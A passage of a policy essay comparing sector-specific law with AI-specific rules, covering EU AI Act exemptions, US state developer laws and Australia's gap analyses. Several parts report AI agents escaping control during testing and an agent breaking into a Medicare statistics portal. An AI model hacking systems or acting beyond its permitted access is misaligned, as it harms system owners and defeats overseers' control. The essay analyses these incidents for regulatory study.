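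In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under a much older law, the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asked the court to end a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's summary, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and accuses the company of stonewalling investigators (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

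If the state wins, the case will be good evidence that existing law can apply to an AI failure that belongs to no sector, but weaker evidence that existing law is sufficient. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations in a way that produces a far larger penalty, and the state also wants restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. But the Unfair Competition Law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the earlier incidents as they happened.

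### Can rules for developers replace rules for sectors?

An optimistic supporter of sector exemptions can conclude from this that device and machinery regulators should oversee the products they know, while AI regulators concentrate on the few companies whose models are used across many industries. Correcting one model could improve the scan reader, the loan assistant and the robot together.

The 2026 amendments go partway toward this. The AI Office alone now enforces the AI Act against systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. The exceptions are products covered by Annex I and certain systems from financial institutions, which stay with other authorities. Lawmakers also required that the AI Office have adequate resources but left the amount to be set in the budget.

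Model developers have often argued that regulation should mostly apply where someone uses a model. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which *TIME* published the next year, OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Google asked the White House in 2025 for sector-specific rules, and said that the companies deploying a model are often best placed to understand the risks of its use. Neither company claimed that existing law is sufficient for every AI risk.

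That position is reasonable, but it conflicts with what the manufacturers want. Both groups may be sincere, but if developers persuade lawmakers to leave risks to the sectors, and companies in those sectors persuade lawmakers that existing rules are enough, then nobody has a specific duty to check whether the model inside the scan reader was trained on representative data.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company now wants a stricter SB 53, after a hack that fell outside the existing disclosure rules. The request deserves some credit because OpenAI would have to comply with the stricter law. So would its competitors, some of which, including Anthropic and Meta, disclosed similar incidents within days.

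The state laws also show why rules for developers can't replace sector rules. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. In the first section's example, hospitals missed 1,000 more lung cancers a year than the scan tool's brochure implied. That could kill far more than 50 people, but SB 53 would not treat it as a catastrophic risk, because the deaths would result from separate, ordinary misses. Only device law or the AI Act's high-risk duties target that sort of failure.

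New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate developers, not the products built on their models. From January 2027, New York will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), which is an improvement on relying on the developer's own account.

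These laws partly enforce safety frameworks that developers write themselves. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it, and the dispute was partly over what its own framework required. A developer can reduce its duties by writing its framework vaguely, much as a chatbot company can by disclaiming a medical purpose. But the frameworks can still influence what developers do. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, after saying that the model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

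Critics of the exemptions worry more about the gaps between regimes. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls the move of machinery to Section B "a dangerous carve-out for industrial AI" in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). That is premature, because the Commission still has until August 2028 to put equivalent requirements in place. The worry that one exemption will lead to others is more persuasive when applied to the information model developers give their customers. Suppose a developer has 100 customers with high-risk products: 40 machine makers, 40 device makers and 20 banks. Without exemptions, all 100 could insist on a written agreement, and the developer would have good reason to prepare thorough test results once and send them to everyone. With machinery exempt, 60 can insist. If devices are exempted too, only the 20 banks can, and the developer may find it cheaper to argue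 with each of them than to prepare those results.

Legislators who wrote rules for developers don't seem to think those rules are enough, even for the risks they were meant to address. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who sponsored the California and New York laws, joined an Illinois legislator in asking AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. The legislators called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all".

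## How could a claim of coverage be tested before an exemption is granted?

A gap assessment could test whether device law already covers the risks of AI. When MedTech Europe asked lawmakers in 2020 to keep medical devices out of an AI law, it accepted that such an assessment might find risks that device law had missed. It wanted lawmakers to fill any gaps within existing regulations as far as possible. Critics who think device law is inadequate could accept the same procedure, since it doesn't settle the result in advance.

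The best-known comparisons in Europe came late. TÜV AI.Lab published its analysis of the product laws while EU institutions were already arguing about the 2026 amendments, and the European Banking Authority compared banking law with the AI Act more than a year after the Act entered into force. Both compared legal texts, but an assessor can also test the rules against known failures or check whether regulators can enforce them.

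### What each method finds and misses

Comparing texts is the method that takes the least work. An analyst lists the duties in an AI law, or the known risks of AI, and looks for a matching provision in sectoral law. Australia's regulator of medicines and medical devices, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), did something like this in 2025, and the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) recommends its review as a template. The TGA found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, but thought the definitions of several terms, including "manufacturer", might need to change. Reading the text is the right way to find a problem like that, because it shows where an unclear definition of "manufacturer" would leave it unclear who has a manufacturer's duties for an AI device.

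But reading the text can't show whether a duty works. The MDR and the AI Act both require monitoring after sale, so a comparison would show a match even if the chest-scan firm's monitoring plan mostly counts complaints. The Productivity Commission also points out that AI may make an illegal act much more common, or make it harder to prove who is liable. Comparing texts would not reveal these problems either, since the wording of a fraud law stays the same when fraud becomes more common.

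An assessor replays a failure by taking a documented case and working out what existing law required at each stage, using questions like the four in the first section. This shows where the law failed. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, never went through device review, so a stricter rule on clinical evidence would have made no difference.

The result depends on which failures the assessor knows about. Suppose, with invented figures, that imaging software fails 40 times in a year, crashing in 20 cases and missing cancers in one group of patients in the other 20. Hospitals notice 18 of the crashes but only 2 of the missed-cancer failures. If existing duties are adequate for every crash and for none of the missed cancers, the law scores 90% in a replay of the 20 known failures, but would score 50% if all 40 were included. An assessor can reduce this bias by testing products directly, as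 the Michigan researchers did with Epic's model.

Hindsight is the other difficulty. Someone who knows that a robot's camera missed workers in blue overalls will easily conclude that a general duty to assess risks required a test with blue overalls. A fairer test would be to give the original file to reviewers who don't know what went wrong and see what they ask for.

Finally, an assessor can check whether a regulator has the staff, data and powers to enforce its rules. Staff numbers don't show whether anyone can spot an unrepresentative dataset. Submitting a flawed file tests this more directly. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, sent a fake plan for a clinical trial of an invented surgical gel to three private boards that review research on people. Two rejected it and one approved it. A ministry could test notified bodies similarly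 by submitting a file for a tool that reads medical scans, with data drawn entirely from five hospitals in wealthy areas.

A check of a regulator's capacity goes out of date quickly. A reassuring result from 2024, for instance, would have meant little after the FDA lost staff in early 2025. And even a capable regulator can't enforce a duty that isn't in the law.

### One device, one loan model and one car

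The table applies the question to three systems from earlier sections: the chest-scan tool under the MDR, a large American bank's loan model (which isn't generative), and a European car that steers itself on motorways while the driver watches the road. It leaves out the AI Act's duties. A law "prevents" a failure if it requires someone to deal with it before people use the system, "detects" it if it requires someone to look for it afterwards, and "corrects" it if it requires a remedy.

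| Failure | Chest-scan tool | Loan model | Motorway system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | May prevent, if the notified body asks for results by patient group | May correct, after a discrimination case | May prevent, if approval tests include the people missing from the data |
| Distribution shift | May detect, if the monitoring plan compares marks with later diagnoses | Does little, though the bank will notice unpaid loans | May detect, through reports after sale |
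| Nobody can explain an output | Does not prevent, but requires clinical evidence that the tool works | Partly corrects, by requiring reasons for a rejection | Does not prevent, but crash recorders show what the car did |
| Users rely on it too much | May prevent, through usability tests | Does little | Partly prevents, by requiring driver monitoring and warnings |
| Software changes after approval | Mostly prevents, if the notified body reviews the change | Does little, since guidance on retesting is not enforceable | Mostly prevents, by requiring a check before each update |

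Seven of the 15 cells contain a "may" or an "if". Nearly every "may" could be summarised as a yes by a trade association or as a no by a campaigner, so a useful gap analysis has to include each condition and evidence of how often it holds.

The loan model also shows why an assessor should separate what the law requires from what firms do anyway. A bank checks for rising defaults because it loses money on them, with or without enforceable guidance. A lender that sells its loans to investors has less reason to check, and a gap analysis based on what large banks do would miss that difference.

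Existing law handles software changes fairly well for the device and the car, but it handles unrepresentative data poorly for all three systems. Exempting device and car makers from the AI Act's rules on substantial modification would therefore weaken protection only a little, while exempting them from its data duties could weaken it a lot. An exemption for a whole sector would remove both the modification rules and the data duties.

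### Australia and the gap analyses

Australia has debated gap analyses more openly than the EU has. In August 2024 its industry department published ten voluntary "guardrails" for AI, on topics such as testing, risk planning and data transparency. A month later it proposed making them mandatory in high-risk settings, with conformity assessments to show compliance.

The Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, opposed this. In an interim report in August 2025, it called for a pause in all work on the mandatory guardrails, according to Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). It wanted agencies to look for gaps in current law first and to treat AI-specific law as a last resort. Agencies would examine how people use AI, how much risk that adds compared with not using AI, and whether existing law could handle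 the added risk with better guidance or enforcement.

The Productivity Commission's final report objected that the guardrails ignored what existing law already did, would have treated all general-purpose models above an unspecified threshold as high-risk, and regulated processes instead of outcomes. The first two objections are reasonable. The third is weaker, because firms often discover bad outcomes in time through testing, and the device rules that the Commission cites as already having similar requirements also regulate processes.

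The Commission prefers laws that address a harm whatever technology causes it. Its best example is a 2024 offence of sharing sexual images of someone without consent, which applies whether the image is real or an AI fake. This approach works when a prosecutor can identify the person who did the harm. It is harder to write such a law for a tool that misses cancers on scans. The Commission accepts that general rules are sometimes not enough and that some products need specific ones, such as Australia's design rules for cars.

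On 2 December 2025 the Australian government dropped the mandatory guardrails. Under its National AI Plan, quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, called this a major reversal.

Most of the gap analyses did not exist yet. The Productivity Commission knew of three complete ones, by the health department, the TGA and the Treasury. The banking and insurance regulator was monitoring AI but had not announced a public review. The Commission urged the government to finish the work quickly, but its test requires a gap analysis only before lawmakers pass an AI law, not before they decide to do without one.

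The Australian Government repeated its position in its April response, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026). Two months later, an OpenAI agent doing research on the internet broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the government until mid-September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no sign the agent had obtained personal details. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

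The government then reviewed the failure. The *Terms of Reference*, issued by the prime minister's department (PM&C) on 24 September, required reviewers to examine whether current offences, penalties and enforcement were sufficient to deter such incidents. That was a good question, but outsiders can't judge the answer because the government published 18 recommendations and withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Services Australia, one of the agencies that helped with the review, ran the portal that the agent had entered.

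On 10 November the government accepted all the recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, developers of the most capable models would have to report incidents, publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation. In *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, Neely (2026) expects legislation in early 2027.

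This is only a partial retreat from existing law. The planned standards apply to model developers, so a hospital or bank that uses AI will still mostly be subject to the older rules, which the government is also amending. Neely notes that from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. A loan applicant can then learn that software was involved, but the rule doesn't require the lender to test it.

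The Medicare breach is also poor evidence about whether the TGA's rules work for scan tools, but it does show a weakness in the Productivity Commission's method. If each agency looks for gaps in its own field, an agent that belongs to no field may be missed. The Commission wanted the new AI Safety Institute to help coordinate the reviews, but the institute was still recruiting staff in March 2026, according to *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026).

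### Delay and conflicts of interest

Critics of the Commission's plan worried that gap analyses would become a way to postpone rules. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025) argued that delaying safeguards could expose people to significant harm. In the Commission's inquiry, business groups and companies such as Amazon generally wanted the gap analyses finished before any mandatory rules were introduced. Unions and several children's organisations were among those who disagreed.

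The Productivity Commission replied that rules drafted without the gap analyses can't fit properly with other laws. That is fair, but one gap analysis can lead to another. Many of the TGA's findings called for further review, and the agency planned more consultation through 2026. The Commission told the government to finish the analyses "as soon as possible" but set no deadline.

As a compromise, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney proposed doing a quick, high-level gap analysis in parallel with work on the guardrails. The Commission objected that the guardrails would still be designed without the results. That would probably have been true of the first draft, but lawmakers can amend a draft, or even a law, as the EU did in 2026.

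A deadline with a default would deal with delay more directly. If nobody had published a gap analysis for a sector by a set date, the AI duties would apply to that sector. Firms would then have a reason to supply their evidence quickly. But the duties would also apply to them if an understaffed regulator missed the date, so lawmakers would have to fund the work.

Industry influence is harder to prevent because firms hold much of the evidence. The Commission wants the regulator with the relevant expertise to run each analysis, consult consumer groups and outside experts as well as industry, and publish the result. Publication is the most useful of these safeguards because it lets others check the reasoning. But a regulator may be reluctant to find fault with its own rules. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, also wants the government to set capability requirements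 for the people who test high-risk models and investigate incidents.

It would help if someone other than the industry chose the failures that existing law is tested against. MedTech Europe's 2020 answer went through the risks one by one but left out unrepresentative training data, so a gap analysis based on it would have found device law largely adequate.

### Ways to make an exemption conditional

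Even a good gap analysis will leave many cells marked "may", so lawmakers have to decide what happens while coverage is uncertain. They can combine several of the designs below.

One option is to treat compliance with an existing rule as compliance with a specific AI duty, as the AI Act does for most of banks' quality-management duty. Firms avoid doing the same work twice but must still meet their other AI duties. Someone must keep the list of matching rules and duties up to date. Colorado's 2024 exemption for banks relied on supervisory guidance, and federal agencies loosened their main guidance on models in April 2026. A clause that names the exact rule it relies on could lapse automatically when regulators weaken that rule.

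An exemption shouldAn exemption that starts only once equivalent rules are in force avoids a gap in which neither set of rules applies. The European Commission's proposal on medical devices would allow such a gap. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU MDR and IVDR poised to remain main framework for medical AI* (2026), manufacturers might have to document training procedures and robustness tests, but the proposal doesn't expressly require this and leaves the details to later Commission acts.

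American workplace safety law takes the more cautious approach. Under a 1970 statute, a state can take over from the federal regulator if its standards are "at least as effective". The federal regulator may keep enforcing its own standards for at least three years, until it has seen how the state's programme works in practice. This tests the state's enforcement as well as its written standards. But employers may have two regulators in the meantime, and some states have gone decades without final approval.

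Lawmakers can also give an exemption an expiry date, so that the industry has to make its case again with newer evidence. EU competition law had a temporary exemption that let insurers cooperate in ways that might otherwise have been illegal, such as compiling joint statistics on claims. The European Commission narrowed this exemption at its 2010 renewal and let the rest expire in 2017, but it extended a similar one for car repairs and spare parts to 2028. Renewal can become routine, and an expiry date makes planning harder for companies whose products take years to design.

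Regulators can attach mandatory incident reporting to any exemption. NHTSA's 2021 order on crash reports did roughly this for automated driving. The reports provide evidence for the next gap analysis, but they come after the harm and include only what someone noticed. Australia's review suggested covering near misses too, and exploring legal protections for developers who disclose them. Such protections would probably bring in more reports, but they could make it harder to punish a developer for what it discloses.

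The last design applies the AI duties to everyone and lets a regulator remove duplicate duties later. Protection continues while officials learn which duties overlap, but firms pay for the overlap in the meantime. The AI Act now contains such a power, but the European Commission must specify by August 2027 the cases in which it applies. The duties on products start a year later, so the Commission will have to decide before seeing them in use.

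It also matters what happens if the regulator does nothing. American telecoms law lets a company ask the Federal Communications Commission to stop applying a rule to it, and the request succeeds automatically if the agency doesn't refuse in time. In 2006 the agency's four members split evenly over Verizon's request about broadband services for businesses, so the exemption took effect without majority support.
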